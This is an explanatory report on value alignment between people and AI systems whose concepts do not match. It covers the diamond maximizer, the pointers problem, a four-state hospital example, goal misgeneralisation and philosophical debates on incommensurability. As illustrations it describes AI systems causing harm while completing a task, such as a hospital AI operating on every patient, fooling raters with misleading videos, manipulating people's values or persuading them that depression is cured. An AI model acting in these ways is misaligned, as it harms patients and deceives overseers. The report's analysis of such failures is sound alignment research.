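# Value alignment between people and AI systems whose concepts do not match

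## What does it mean for two frameworks not to map onto each other?

Value alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act on what people value. Much of the research studies how a system could find out what people want and what would make it act accordingly. A more basic difficulty is that people state their values in concepts such as "person", "harm" and "consent", while an AI system may predict and plan with concepts that do not match these. A goal that people have stated correctly in their own terms may then refer to the wrong thing in the system's terms, or to nothing at all. Researchers often call this the ontology identification problem, where an "ontology" is the set of concepts an agent uses.

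The standard example is an agent built to make as much diamond as possible. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) asks how to build one, and uses diamond because its physical definition is precise. Another Arbital page, *Ontology identification problem*, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. Suppose that programmers who know about atoms, but not about nuclei, build an AI that represents each atom as an object with a type number and a list of its bonded neighbours. Carbon is type 6, so they write the goal as a count of the type-6 objects whose list holds exactly four other type-6 objects. Then the AI learns nuclear physics. Its best model of the world now contains protons, neutrons and electrons, or quantum fields, but no type-6 objects, so the goal has nothing to count even though the programmers made no mistake in writing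 it.

A person in this position would simply decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and gives no formula for it. An agent that could only consider universes made of atoms could not take this step. Its simplest hypothesis would be that a gigantic computer made of atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding it the results, so it would try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer. Rebinding is also not a purely factual matter. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, and no experiment can settle whether it counts as carbon for someone who cares about diamonds. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee, which has some but not all of the mental parts of a person, is a person.

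A comment under the Arbital page argues that this problem arises only because the goal is written by hand. A system that learned from evidence what "diamond" refers to could relearn it the same way after its model of physics changed. This seems right as a case against hand-coding, but it raises the question of whether what the system learns is what people meant. A system with limited computing power will also face the problem long before it discovers what lies beneath quarks, because its most efficient way of representing diamonds will change.

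### The type argument

A framework is the set of concepts an agent uses to describe, predict and evaluate the world. The agent's world model is its internal model of how the world works, which it uses to predict and plan. Many quantities in a world model, such as temperature or another person's pain, are latent variables, which the agent infers rather than observes directly. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that nearly everything people care about is latent. Eyes receive light, and the brain infers trees, cars and other people's happiness from it. People also want strangers they will never meet to actually be happy, not just seem happy. This raises what the essay calls the pointers problem, which is the question of what in the world, if anything, such a variable refers to.

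A utility function assigns a number to each state of the world, higher for better. A mapping is a rule that says, for each state described in one framework, how it is described in the other. Let H be the set of states as people describe them and A the set of states as the AI describes them. *how are you dealing with ontology identification*, another LessWrong essay, sets out the argument in terms of types, that is, of what kind of input each function accepts:

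- Human values are a function u from H to the real numbers.
- The AI plans over its own states, so it needs a function v from A to the real numbers.
- Something has to join the two, and that is a mapping τ from A to H. The AI can then use v(a) = u(τ(a)).

The mapping runs from the AI's states to the human ones because the AI generates the candidate futures. For each future a, τ gives the description a person would give if they understood what was going on, and u scores that description. Even a perfect account of human values would not remove the need for τ, because the account would be a function on H, and without τ the AI would have no states in H to apply it to.

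Commenters on the essay raised two doubts. One noted that a model of human error could include the mapping, since a person's failure to grasp what the AI knows can count as one more bias. That is technically correct, but whoever builds the model of error then has to build the mapping into it. The other doubt is harder to dismiss. Machine learning succeeds in practice despite many impossibility results, so perhaps it would also produce a good mapping without extra work. The author allowed that this could happen but knew of no evidence for it comparable to the evidence that learned systems generalise well. The type argument cannot settle this empirical question. It shows only that a proposal of this form contains a mapping somewhere, whether or not anyone has examined it.

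Ignoring the difference between H and A also spoils attempts to learn u in the first place. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an observer who watches someone standing in a bike lane. If the observer assumes that the person has the concept of a bike lane, the natural inference is that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle. The paper also tests the idea with algorithms that infer what a simulated walker wants from its route through a small maze. Some obstacles have passable notches, and some walkers do not know this. In two of the three mazes, such a walker cannot reach its preferred goal and settles for the other one. An algorithm that assumed the walker had full knowledge of the maze concluded, with confidence, that it preferred the goal it reached, while an algorithm that inferred the walker's concepts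 and preferences together identified the preferred goal correctly.

Rane and colleagues gave the task to 100 people. In the hard case, 70% identified the true preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Across the four cases, people's judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint algorithm and at 0.76 with the simpler one. A correlation over four points is weak evidence about how people reason, but the mazes clearly show that a wrong assumption about someone's concepts can lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about their values.

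### Four states

How much harm a poor mapping does depends on which distinctions it blurs. For example, a hospital might have four equally likely states. In s1, a patient wants an operation and gets it. In s2, the patient does not want one and does not get one. In s3, the patient gets an operation they do not want, and in s4, the patient wants one but does not get it. People here care about respecting the patient's wishes, so they value s1 and s2 at 1 and s3 and s4 at 0.

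If an AI's framework treats several of these human states as one, no single human description matches the combined state. A mapping can at best give a probability for each human state, and the AI has to work with the average of their values, weighted by those probabilities.

| What the AI distinguishes | In hospital terms | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| s1, s2, s3 and s4 | everything | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
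| {s1, s2} from {s3, s4} | whether the outcome matches the wish | 1 and 0 |
| {s1, s2, s3} from {s4} | whether someone goes without a wanted operation | 2/3 and 0 |
| {s1, s3} from {s2, s4} | whether an operation takes place | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The framework with all four states maps exactly onto the human one. The second is coarser but loses nothing that matters, so a difference between frameworks is not in itself a problem. The last framework gives no guidance, because the AI rates every plan it can describe as equally good, however strongly it aims to respect patients' wishes.

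The third case is the misleading one. The AI has a preference, and it is right on average, but the figure of 2/3 assumes that s1, s2 and s3 stay equally likely once the AI starts to act, and they may not. The surest way to leave nobody without a wanted operation is to operate on everybody. Half of the patients wanted an operation, so the expected value is 1/2, the same as before the AI acted, even though the AI has fully satisfied its own preference.

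Suppose the AI in the last row also has a concept for whether the patient wants an operation, which separates {s1, s4} from {s2, s3}. By itself, this concept is as useless as the AI's other one, with an expected value of 1/2 on either side. Together, the two determine the value of the outcome, which is 1 if the operation is wanted and done or unwanted and not done, and 0 otherwise. Frameworks therefore have to be compared as wholes. Someone who checked the AI's concepts one at a time for a counterpart to "respects the patient's wishes" would find that neither alone carries any information about it, and would report a gap that does not exist.

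Human languages offer many examples of concepts that one group has no word for but can still learn through description. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that a one-line dictionary entry is often enough to align two people's concepts. A culture that has never seen a horse can also learn the concept, but it takes more work, because "horse" has to be built up from anatomy, behaviour and contrasts with other animals. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) picture human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, each containing some concepts the other lacks. They accept that any machine concept may have a long description in ordinary language, but argue that people can't think or talk efficiently with descriptions that long. A concept outside the overlap can therefore still have a counterpart on the other side. A conceptual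 gap in the strict sense exists only when no combination of the other side's concepts can express the missing one.

The opposite mistake is to see the same word on both sides and assume a match. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) describes a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The person has less text and bolder shapes in mind, but the AI produces bright colours and cartoons. The paper therefore defines misalignment by comparing which attributes each side treats as relevant, how these depend on one another, what constraints hold and which considerations come first, rather than by comparing words. The poster is a mild case because both sides have the concepts of colour and text density and can discuss the difference. Agreement on whole sentences can also mislead. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) notes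 that a translation between the theorems two communities accept need not carry over their examples or their ways of investigating.

Sometimes one framework really does lack a distinction that the other makes. Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, try to define exactly when this happens between two languages. They represent a concept as a cloud of points, one for each use of the word in context, as a language model encodes it. A faithful map between two clouds has to send the centre of one close to the centre of the other and preserve the neighbourhood structure within the cloud. If no map does both within set tolerances, the pair is "unalignable". This can happen for the same reason as in the four-state problem. If a language uses honorifics to mark a social distinction and the target language has no way to mark it, every map loses the distinction. The Mandarin phrase xīnkǔ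 le, for example, has four registers that "good job" merges into one. The definition is relative to a particular model and particular tolerances, so "unalignable" means only that no map meets those tolerances for the words as that model encodes them. Hsieh and Lian have not yet reported a systematic evaluation on the test items designed to probe whether neighbourhood structure is preserved.

### Three tests of an adequate mapping

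A perfect mapping is too much to expect, and the second framework in the table shows that it is also unnecessary. In the rest of this report, an adequate mapping is one that passes three tests: it preserves people's ranking of outcomes, including new ones; people have grounds to trust it; and it stays correct as the AI learns. These tests are this report's own, not an established standard.

The first requires a ranking because people rarely have exact numbers to preserve. If the AI must choose between gambles, the ranking must cover gambles too. The first also includes new outcomes because a mapping can fit every situation people have met so far and still fail in ones the AI brings about, such as the hospital that operates on everybody.

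Whether people can trust a mapping needs a separate test, because a correct mapping is of little use to people who cannot tell it from an incorrect one. Suppose people train an AI by rating videos of what it does. *how are you dealing with ontology identification* points out that this already involves a mapping, from each video to what a person watching it would believe. That mapping agrees with the one people want when viewers see what is going on, but it is wrong when they are fooled, and their ratings cannot reveal the error.

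As for stability, *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on how an AI's framework might change, distinguishes two kinds of learning. An agent may come to believe that a particular thing exists, such as a dog called Fido, or it may give up a whole class of things and conclude that there are no such things as dogs. The first kind leaves a mapping intact, but the second can break it. The essay describes the danger that an AI with a safety rule about human beings might stop believing in human beings. The AI could ask its programmers whenever its framework shifts, but according to Arbital, "programmer" is also a concept in that framework and may have shifted too.

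### Incommensurable frameworks and incommensurable values

Philosophers call two things incommensurable when they have no common measure. The term comes from geometry, where it described the side and the diagonal of a square (Oberheim and Hoyningen-Huene 2024, *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*). In 1962 it became controversial as a description of successive scientific theories, and Thomas Kuhn's use of it is the best known. The term means something else in ethics, and the two senses are easy to confuse.

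Incommensurable frameworks lack common concepts. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) give the example of an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist who share the word "motion" but cannot assess each other's claims, because one is explaining changes of quality and the other the paths of projectiles. They also describe an adult sharing out juice with a young child who has no concept of volume and thinks the taller glass holds more. Both may want equal shares, but they will still disagree about whether the shares are equal.

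Incommensurable values are goods with no common scale, and one person can face them within a single framework. *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be. Philosophers disagree about how to explain this. John Broome attributes such cases to vagueness, while Ruth Chang proposes a fourth relation, "on a par", alongside better, worse and equal. On any of these accounts, the person understands both careers well.

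In the terms of the type argument, τ fails in the juice example and u fails in the example of the two careers. If some goods have no common scale, no real-valued function can represent what people value, because any two real numbers are ordered. An AI that shared every human concept would face the same difficulty. The adequacy test still works in such cases, because it requires that people's ranking be preserved, including the pairs they leave unranked.

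Raz's small-improvement test also distinguishes the two in practice. The AI that knows only whether an operation took place has two options worth 1/2 each, which resembles the lawyer's predicament. But raising the value of s1 from 1 to 1.1 breaks the tie, because the options are then worth 0.55 and 0.5. The AI starts operating on people without any idea whether they want it.

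## How does a conceptual gap differ from a specification error?

The hospital AI that operates on everybody could have gone wrong in three different ways, and each needs its own repair.

The AI might distinguish all four states but have the wrong instructions. Suppose the hospital told it to make sure nobody goes without an operation they want, but forgot about people who do not want one. That instruction gives s3, the unwanted operation, a value of 1 where people would give it 0. This is a specification error, a goal stated wrongly in concepts that both sides share. The hospital can correct it by adding a sentence about unwanted operations. The AI can follow the new sentence because it can already tell a wanted operation from an unwanted one.

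The hospital might instead state the goal correctly but train the AI on a ward where every patient wants an operation. Operating on everybody there earns the same reward as respecting people's wishes, so the AI could learn either. If it has learned to operate on everybody, nobody will find out until it meets a reluctant patient. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system that behaved correctly in training pursues a different goal in new situations. Rewording the goal would not have prevented this, but including a few reluctant patients in the training might have.

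An AI whose framework lumps s1, s2 and s3 together has a conceptual gap. Even if the hospital states the right goal and trains the AI on every kind of patient, the AI has only two states to assign values to. It can prefer the lump, prefer s4 or be indifferent, and none of these amounts to respecting patients' wishes. A clearer instruction does not help, because the AI cannot represent the distinction that the instruction draws. More varied training does not help either. The AI gets a high reward for a wanted operation and a low one for an unwanted operation, but it represents both as the same outcome, so it treats the difference as noise and learns the average reward.

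All three AIs operate on everybody, so we cannot tell from their behaviour alone which repair to try. The last two are also harder to distinguish than the example suggests, because training can change a system's concepts as well as its goals. An AI that kept getting rewards it could not predict might come to represent patients' wishes in order to predict those rewards. This would close the conceptual gap only if somebody could give the right reward in every case.

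### What retraining takes for granted

Research on goal misgeneralisation makes this condition explicit. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, so a mouse that learned to go to the corner did almost as well as one that learned to go to the cheese. They prove that ordinary training can produce the corner-seeking mouse if layouts that separate the two goals are rare enough. The threshold depends on how far below the best possible score training is allowed to stop. In their experiments, such layouts had to make up about 10% of the training layouts in two environments, and about 1% in a third, for ordinary training to produce the intended goal.

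In another experiment, an adversary picked the layouts. It looks for high regret, the gap between what the mouse achieved and what it could have achieved, so if the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary will move the cheese somewhere else. With ideal training, this guarantees nearly optimal behaviour on any mix of the possible layouts. In practice, it usually worked with fewer of the revealing layouts than ordinary training needed. The strongest version, which could calculate regret exactly, worked even when only one layout in 100,000 was revealing. A version that had to estimate regret did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated environment.

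All of this depends on a reliable reward for the true goal in situations where the two goals call for different behaviour, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. Such a reward is easy to provide in a maze, since the program stores the cheese's location. A conceptual gap can make it unavailable. Once the diamond maximiser models the world as quantum fields instead of atoms, a reward function written for type-6 objects gives no sensible score to any of the new states. An adversary could search those states forever without finding one in which the AI had demonstrably failed.

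### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* traces the difficulty to the inputs of human values. An August 2026 overview of alignment research, *the open problems of the ai alignment field and their cruxes*, still lists it under the open problem of value learning. Wentworth replaces the human with an idealised agent that has a causal model of the world, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. This agent has no biases, so irrationality causes none of the problems that follow.

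The agent's utility depends on the true values of latent variables, which its observations do not fully determine. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video.

The model is also much too large for the agent to work out in full, but choosing only requires comparing the options. If utility is a sum Σ f(Xᵢ) over everybody in the world and a decision affects only X₃, the agent can compare f(X₃) under each option and ignore everyone else. This approach, which programmers call lazy evaluation, lets people care about strangers they have never thought about.

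An AI that wants to help this agent therefore has to optimise a function whose inputs are variables in somebody else's model. Those inputs can be unavailable for different reasons:

- They may be absent from the AI's model, and from the world. Someone may want ghosts to be happy, and there are no ghosts.
- The person may never have computed them. Nobody has an estimate of the happiness of each stranger in Mumbai, so the AI has no estimate to copy.
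- No data may settle them. If someone pays to have their name engraved on a spacecraft that then leaves the solar system, they may never learn whether the engraver did it.

Only the ghosts involve a concept without a counterpart. In the other two cases, the AI may understand what a stranger's happiness or an engraved name is and lack only a human judgement to learn from. But those cases explain why asking people, the obvious way to find a counterpart, is unreliable.

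Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks the person to rank them. In one world, a genocide is happening in a country that rarely makes the news. The person doesn't notice it and ranks that world as highly as an otherwise identical one without the genocide. When a picture shows mass graves, probably in a news broadcast, the person ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead requires them to foresee the consequences, and some actions will not fit their model of the world at all. Wentworth gives the example of explaining genetic engineering to premodern people.

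Behaviour alone cannot show whether someone cares about the world or only about how it appears to them. Suppose an agent observes O and chooses the action a that maximises the expected value of its utility u(X), where X stands for the latent variables. That expected value, given O and a, is a function w(O, a) of the agent's own observations and actions. Another agent that cared only about w would make the same choices.

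If the AI plans with the person's model, its predictions will be as poor as theirs, but if it plans with its own model, the variables that the person values may not be defined.

Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing the essay, pointed out that Peter de Blanc had earlier described a very similar problem for a single agent that changes its own framework. Kosoy's main criticism was that the essay treats the person's model as fixed, although people learn. In Kosoy's alternative, a person has one basic set of states with a reward function r, and many hypotheses about what the world is like. Each hypothesis has its own states and an interpretation ι that maps them onto the basic ones, so the reward for a state s is r(ι(s)). This explains how someone can value things sensibly before knowing any physics. But it has the same form as v(a) = u(τ(a)) and takes the interpretation as given, so somebody still has to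 supply one for the AI's hypotheses.

### Problems that resemble it

In a follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Abram Demski separates the mismatch between frameworks from several problems that people often discuss along with it:

- Amplified values: people cannot evaluate whole worlds, so someone has to define what they would conclude if they could think for longer or more clearly.
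- Compressed pointers: nobody can write out everything people value, so the AI needs a short description that tells it what to learn.
- Identifiability: many combinations of values and errors fit the same behaviour, and even unlimited data may not single out the right one.
- Manipulation: an AI that is still uncertain about people's values may have a reason to change them into values that are easier to satisfy.

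Goodhart's law underlies all of these; here it means that strongly optimising an approximation of people's values tends to give bad results. A conceptual mismatch would remain even if researchers solved the identifiability problem and could extract a person's values exactly, because those values would still be expressed in the person's concepts rather than the AI's.

Demski uses depression as an example. People talk about it as one hidden condition that causes many symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI might model every symptom and link but have no variable for depression, while people cannot hold that much detail in mind and just want depression gone. The AI should not try to convince them that it has cured depression, or adopt their cruder model, because it would then lose the knowledge that made it useful.

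This example may not be a conceptual gap in the strict sense, since some combination of symptoms might express what people mean. But the people in it could not check a proposed combination themselves. Demski suggests that they could still have good reasons to believe that the AI tracks depression better than they do, much as they might trust an outstanding psychiatrist. Those reasons could justify trusting a mapping, but they would not provide one.

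Demski also gives a harder version of the ghost example, in which a society justifies honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by the need to keep its ancestors' ghosts happy, and then learns that there are no ghosts. Its members could keep the values and drop the explanation, drop every value they had justified this way, or ask of each value whether they would have held it anyway. The discovery does not determine which they should do, and they may not trust their own first reaction. An AI that correctly predicted this reaction would still not know what they would endorse after thinking it over.

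A commenter on the essay doubts that such cases matter much, because most of what people care about, such as protecting their family, does not depend on ghosts. That is probably right about ghosts, but the argument is weaker for a concept like "person", because a large share of people's other values depend on it.

### Inferring concepts and values together

Some differences between frameworks are much easier to deal with. In the mazes that Rane and colleagues used, the observer knew everything the walker knew and more. They illustrate the mazes with a story about Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she gets her coffee at the restaurant.

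The usual way to infer what she wants is inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the reward that would explain it. Let ζ be the observed path, R the reward and T the rules for where each move leads. The observer computes

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T) P(R),

which assumes that Alice planned with the true rules. Rane and colleagues replace these with the rules as she understands them, T̃, and infer both unknowns together:

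P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃).

In the difficult case, an observer who assumes the walker has full knowledge must treat at least one of the three walks as a mistake, and fewer mistakes are needed if the walker prefers the goal it visited twice. The joint method can explain all three walks without any mistakes, because a walker that prefers the goal it visited once and does not know about the passable notches would have taken the same paths. The single visit is informative because it happened in the only maze where the walker could reach that goal without using a notch.

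In this case, 70% of human participants answered correctly, well above the 50% expected from guessing. But the instructions had told them that people might overlook the notches, and that everyone goes to their favourite colour if it seems accessible. So the study shows that people can reason about someone else's concepts when told which concept may be missing, but it is much weaker evidence that they do so unprompted.

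In a later paper, Rane and colleagues argue that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can try to align their values. The mazes support a slightly different view, because the algorithm works out concepts and values at the same time, and each helps to identify the other.

More importantly, the observer can map this gap. Its concepts include the walker's, so it can translate its own description into the walker's by treating every notch as a wall. The researchers also knew in advance which feature the walker might miss and built that possibility into the algorithm. They accept that such a simple, hand-coded model would not be enough in real settings. If none of an AI's candidates for T̃ matches how a person sees the world, more observations will only make it more confident in the wrong candidate that fits best.

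### How much can a wrong assumption cost?

Rane and colleagues also give an upper bound on the value lost by ignoring the difference between T and T̃:

loss ≤ γ|R|max / (1 − γ)² × mismatch.

Here γ is the discount factor, so a reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ of its size, and |R|max is the largest absolute reward. For each state and action, the absolute differences between the two predicted probabilities of every possible next state add up to a total. The mismatch is the largest of these totals, and it ranges from 0 to 2.

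With γ = 0.9 and |R|max = 1, the highest possible total reward is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A mismatch of 0.1 means that, in the worst case, the two sets of rules disagree about where 5% of the probability goes. The bound on the lost reward is then 0.9 × 1/0.01 × 0.1 = 9, so it doesn't rule out losing nearly all the reward to a small disagreement about how the world works. The bound is this large because 1 − γ is squared in the denominator. The square reflects two effects: a small error at each step changes how often the agent ends up in each state, and the reward then adds up over the same long future.

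The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020), the source of the bound, describes it as tight and supports this with an example. In the expert's world, the good action leads to a bad state 5% of the time. In the learner's world, the good action never fails, but the learner tries to match how often the expert ended up in each state, so it deliberately takes the bad action 5% of the time. The resulting loss is γ/(1 − γ) × 0.1 = 0.9, a tenth of the bound. The example confirms that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch, but not that it can reach 9.

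There are two further reasons for caution about the theorem. Viano and colleagues' theorem concerns an expert who acts in a different environment from the observer, whereas Alice acts in the same city and only pictures it differently. Rane and colleagues cite the theorem without proving it for her situation. The bound is also uninformative in their mazes. A walker who mistakes a notch for a wall expects to stay put when walking into it, but the move would succeed. If moves in the maze are certain, the mismatch is 2, the largest possible, and the same figures give a bound of 180, even though no two ways of behaving can differ by more than 20. The evidence that a missing concept leads to wrong conclusions about values comes from the simulations, and the theorem adds little to it.

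### Is a conceptual gap just a mistake under another name?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that conceptual gaps are a separate kind of failure. Someone who gives a high rating to a faked video might lack the concepts to understand what the AI did, or might have good values and a bias towards trusting videos. Both explanations fit the rating, so the sceptic could propose treating every gap as human error and studying the errors.

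The redescription works on paper, but as with the type argument, it only moves the mapping into the model of human error, where somebody still has to find it. Let d be the process, errors included, that turns a person's values u into their behaviour π, so that π = d(u). The AI needs v = u∘τ, the same values applied to its own states. If τ has an inverse, one can define a new process d′ that starts from v:

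d′(v) = d(v∘τ⁻¹) = d(u) = π.

No such inverse exists for the hospital AI with only two states, because any v it can hold gives s1, s2 and s3 the same number. No conversion can then recover the fact that people value s3 at 0.

One could leave τ out and let d′ produce the observed behaviour whatever v is. That would fit the data perfectly, but the AI would learn nothing about v, because v could then be anything. Stuart Armstrong showed that this is a serious problem for learning values in general. According to Demski, a preference for simple explanations does not remove the problem, and may even favour values with the sign reversed. Wentworth's example also counts against the sceptic, because its agent reasons perfectly. The agent may have an incomplete picture of the world, but its reasoning contains no bias to correct, and the pointers problem still arises.

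A conceptual gap could count as a specification error. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) borrows the principal-agent framework from economics, in which one party acts on behalf of another, and holds that misalignment arises whenever the AI's objectives are mis-specified or the two sides have different information. This account seems to leave no room for a conceptual gap as a third category.

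Both labels can be stretched to cover the examples. The programmers of the diamond maximiser can be said to have specified the wrong goal, but the right one would have been a function on the states of a physics they had never heard of, and they would have needed the mapping from their own concepts to that physics to write it. The hospital can also be said to know something its AI does not, namely who wants an operation. Telling the AI would fix an ordinary difference in information, but it would not help an AI that cannot represent the difference between a wanted and an unwanted operation. The scheme may well be a good account of where misalignment comes from. As a guide to repairs, however, it groups cases that can be fixed by rewording the goal or supplying a fact with cases that need a translation between concepts.

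The sceptic is right that the choice of label is partly a matter of convenience. Calling Alice's ignorance an error does no harm, because the observer already knows how to translate between her picture of the city and its own. Studying human error may also reveal when people are best informed, which would make their feedback more useful. But a detailed account of human error tends to need a translation between concepts too. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) models what people believe when they judge an AI's behaviour. Its formalism includes the person's ontology, the ambiguity that remains after feedback, and translations from one ontology to another.

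## Could a framework be so foreign that nothing in it translates?

The hospital AI lacked one distinction but shared the rest of its concepts with people. A framework could in principle differ far more. If no human concept had a counterpart in an AI's framework, there would be no mapping to look for. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this idea makes sense, using human languages and scientific theories as examples. W. V. Quine thought the evidence always permits several incompatible translations. Thomas Kuhn thought two frameworks can lack common terms in some areas, although people can learn both. Donald Davidson thought nobody could have grounds for calling something a framework if none of it translated.

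### Too many translations

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagines a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. A speaker whose word applied to rabbit stages would agree to "Gavagai?" on exactly the same occasions as a speaker whose word applied to rabbits.

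The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first need a translation of "same". As the encyclopedia article *Quine Willard van Orman* explains, the words that one translator renders as "is this the same rabbit as that?" could equally be rendered by another as "is this a rabbit stage of the same series as that?" Both translators get sensible answers because each has adjusted their translation of the rest of the language to fit.

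This kind of indeterminacy may be harmless for values. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) describes Quine as claiming that the choice of scheme does not significantly affect which sentences come out true. An AI that took people to care about series of person-stages, and made every compensating adjustment, would rank outcomes just as people do. Problems arise when a mapping makes only some of the adjustments. An AI that counted rabbit stages as rabbits would not distinguish one rabbit that lives for ten years from ten rabbits that live for one year each. People could discover that mistake by asking about such a case.

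Quine's general thesis is stronger. He held that one could map the sentences of a language onto one another so that everybody's dispositions to speak stayed the same, yet some sentences were paired with others that were not even loosely equivalent. Two mappings might then disagree about whether an outcome contains suffering, and no answer anyone would give could settle which was right. The rabbit example does not establish this, since whole sentences keep their truth values in it. Engineers can also inspect an AI's internal states, which Quine's linguist could not do with a speaker, though somebody still has to interpret what they find. Researchers working on the theory of natural latents instead look for conditions under which two world models must share certain variables.

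### Terms without equivalents

Kuhn came to the problem through passages in old scientific texts that looked like nonsense. He decided that modern readers were giving the words their later meanings. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) recalls his original claim that when a new theory changes the meaning of words such as "force" and "mass", at least some words of each theory cannot be defined in the other's language. Most of the words could still be definable. McDowell (2025) argues that Kuhn's thesis was always local in this sense, though many readers think he retreated to it from a more sweeping one.

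In *The Road Since Structure* (1990), Kuhn traces the difficulty to words that sort things into kinds, such as "dog", "gold" and "planet". Two kinds can share members only if one includes the other, so nothing is both a dog and a cat. When people find a creature that breaks the rule, such as the duck-billed platypus, they have to redraw part of the classification rather than just add a word.

In one of Kuhn's examples, Ptolemy counted the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth, while Copernicus counted the Earth but not the Sun or the Moon. The two categories overlap, but neither contains the other, so neither side can simply adopt the other's term alongside its own. Kuhn concludes that nobody can express the content of "planets travel around the sun" in Ptolemy's classification.

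We can convert the old category of planets to the new one by listing the old planets, removing the Sun and the Moon, and adding the Earth. This list works for every body the astronomers knew about, but it does not settle whether a newly discovered body belongs. A mapping built this way would preserve people's ranking of familiar outcomes but could fail on new ones.

Kuhn thought the two sides could still understand each other. A historian can learn the old classification and become bilingual without being able to translate, but must then remember which community they are talking to. An AI might likewise learn human concepts alongside its own, though it is unclear whether this would supply the mapping τ from its states to human descriptions.

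In an example Kuhn borrows from the linguist John Lyons, no single French sentence is true in exactly the cases where "the cat sat on the mat" is true, because French divides floor coverings differently, into *tapis*, *paillasson*, *carpette* and so on. Yet for each particular cat on a mat, some French sentence describes the scene. The mapping τ also works case by case, since it needs a human description for each state but not a human definition for each of the AI's terms. Kuhn's incommensurability therefore does not by itself rule out an adequate mapping.

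The French word *tapis* covers both mats and rugs. Someone who speaks French and English can look at a cat and say which one it is on, but if they are told only that it is on a *tapis*, they may be unable to say. The same problem arises when an AI considers a possible future, because no one can observe that future and the AI's description is all there is to go on. If the description omits the details that a human distinction depends on, knowing both vocabularies will not recover them.

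### Davidson's objection

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, noticed that people who argue for radical differences between frameworks describe those differences in ordinary English. Kuhn explains what scientists believed before a revolution in the vocabulary that came after it. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf used English to convey the meaning of Hopi sentences, although he thought that the two languages could not "be calibrated". Kuhn's distinction between learning and translating answers some of this, since a historian can teach readers old terms instead of translating them. Davidson's main argument goes further:

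1. Having a framework goes with having a language, and languages that translate into each other express the same framework. A completely foreign framework would need a language that we could not translate at all.
2. Something must make it a language even so. The usual proposals are that a language organises the world or experience, or that it fits them.
3. Organising requires several things to organise. One can arrange the shoes and shirts in a closet, but it makes no sense to arrange the closet itself and leave its contents alone. To recognise that speakers are organising the world, we have to pick out some of the same objects as they do.
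4. A theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true. A foreign framework would therefore have to be "largely true but not translatable".
5. We do not understand truth in another language independently of translation. Alfred Tarski's test for a theory of truth requires it to yield statements like "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white", where the second half translates the first.

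If this is right, we could never identify something as a framework and also find that none of it translates. Adding an intermediate language does not avoid the problem. Suppose Saturnian translates into English and Plutonian into Saturnian, but Plutonian does not translate into English. Davidson asks how we would know that a Saturnian speaker was translating Plutonian. If the speaker seemed to tell us so, we would have reason to wonder whether we had understood Saturnian.

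Davidson accepts that translation can fail locally, because the successful translation around a failure makes it intelligible. But he denies that such failures show a difference in concepts rather than beliefs. If a friend looks at a ketch and calls it a handsome yawl, the friend may have misjudged the boat or may use "yawl" differently. An interpreter has to begin by assuming that speakers are right about most things, a policy that Davidson calls charity. Where disagreement remains, no general principle determines whether the speaker has a false belief or a different concept. For the same reason, Davidson also rejects the conclusion that everybody shares one framework.

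This last part of the argument seems weaker in practice than in principle. Ketches and yawls differ in where the smaller mast stands. If the friend can see the mast clearly and still says "yawl", the better explanation is that the friend uses the word differently. Further questions may never settle whether the friend means something different or holds a false belief, but they can make one answer much more plausible. The answer matters for resolving the mismatch, because supplying a fact corrects only a false belief.

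### What Davidson's argument leaves open

Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that there may be things we cannot conceive of. He imagined a world where everyone has a permanent mental age of nine, so nobody can understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. One of these people might still suspect, correctly, that there are truths none of them can grasp. Anyone among them who used Davidson's argument to call the suspicion meaningless would be wrong. Nagel thinks that some more capable kind of mind could likewise understand truths that we cannot.

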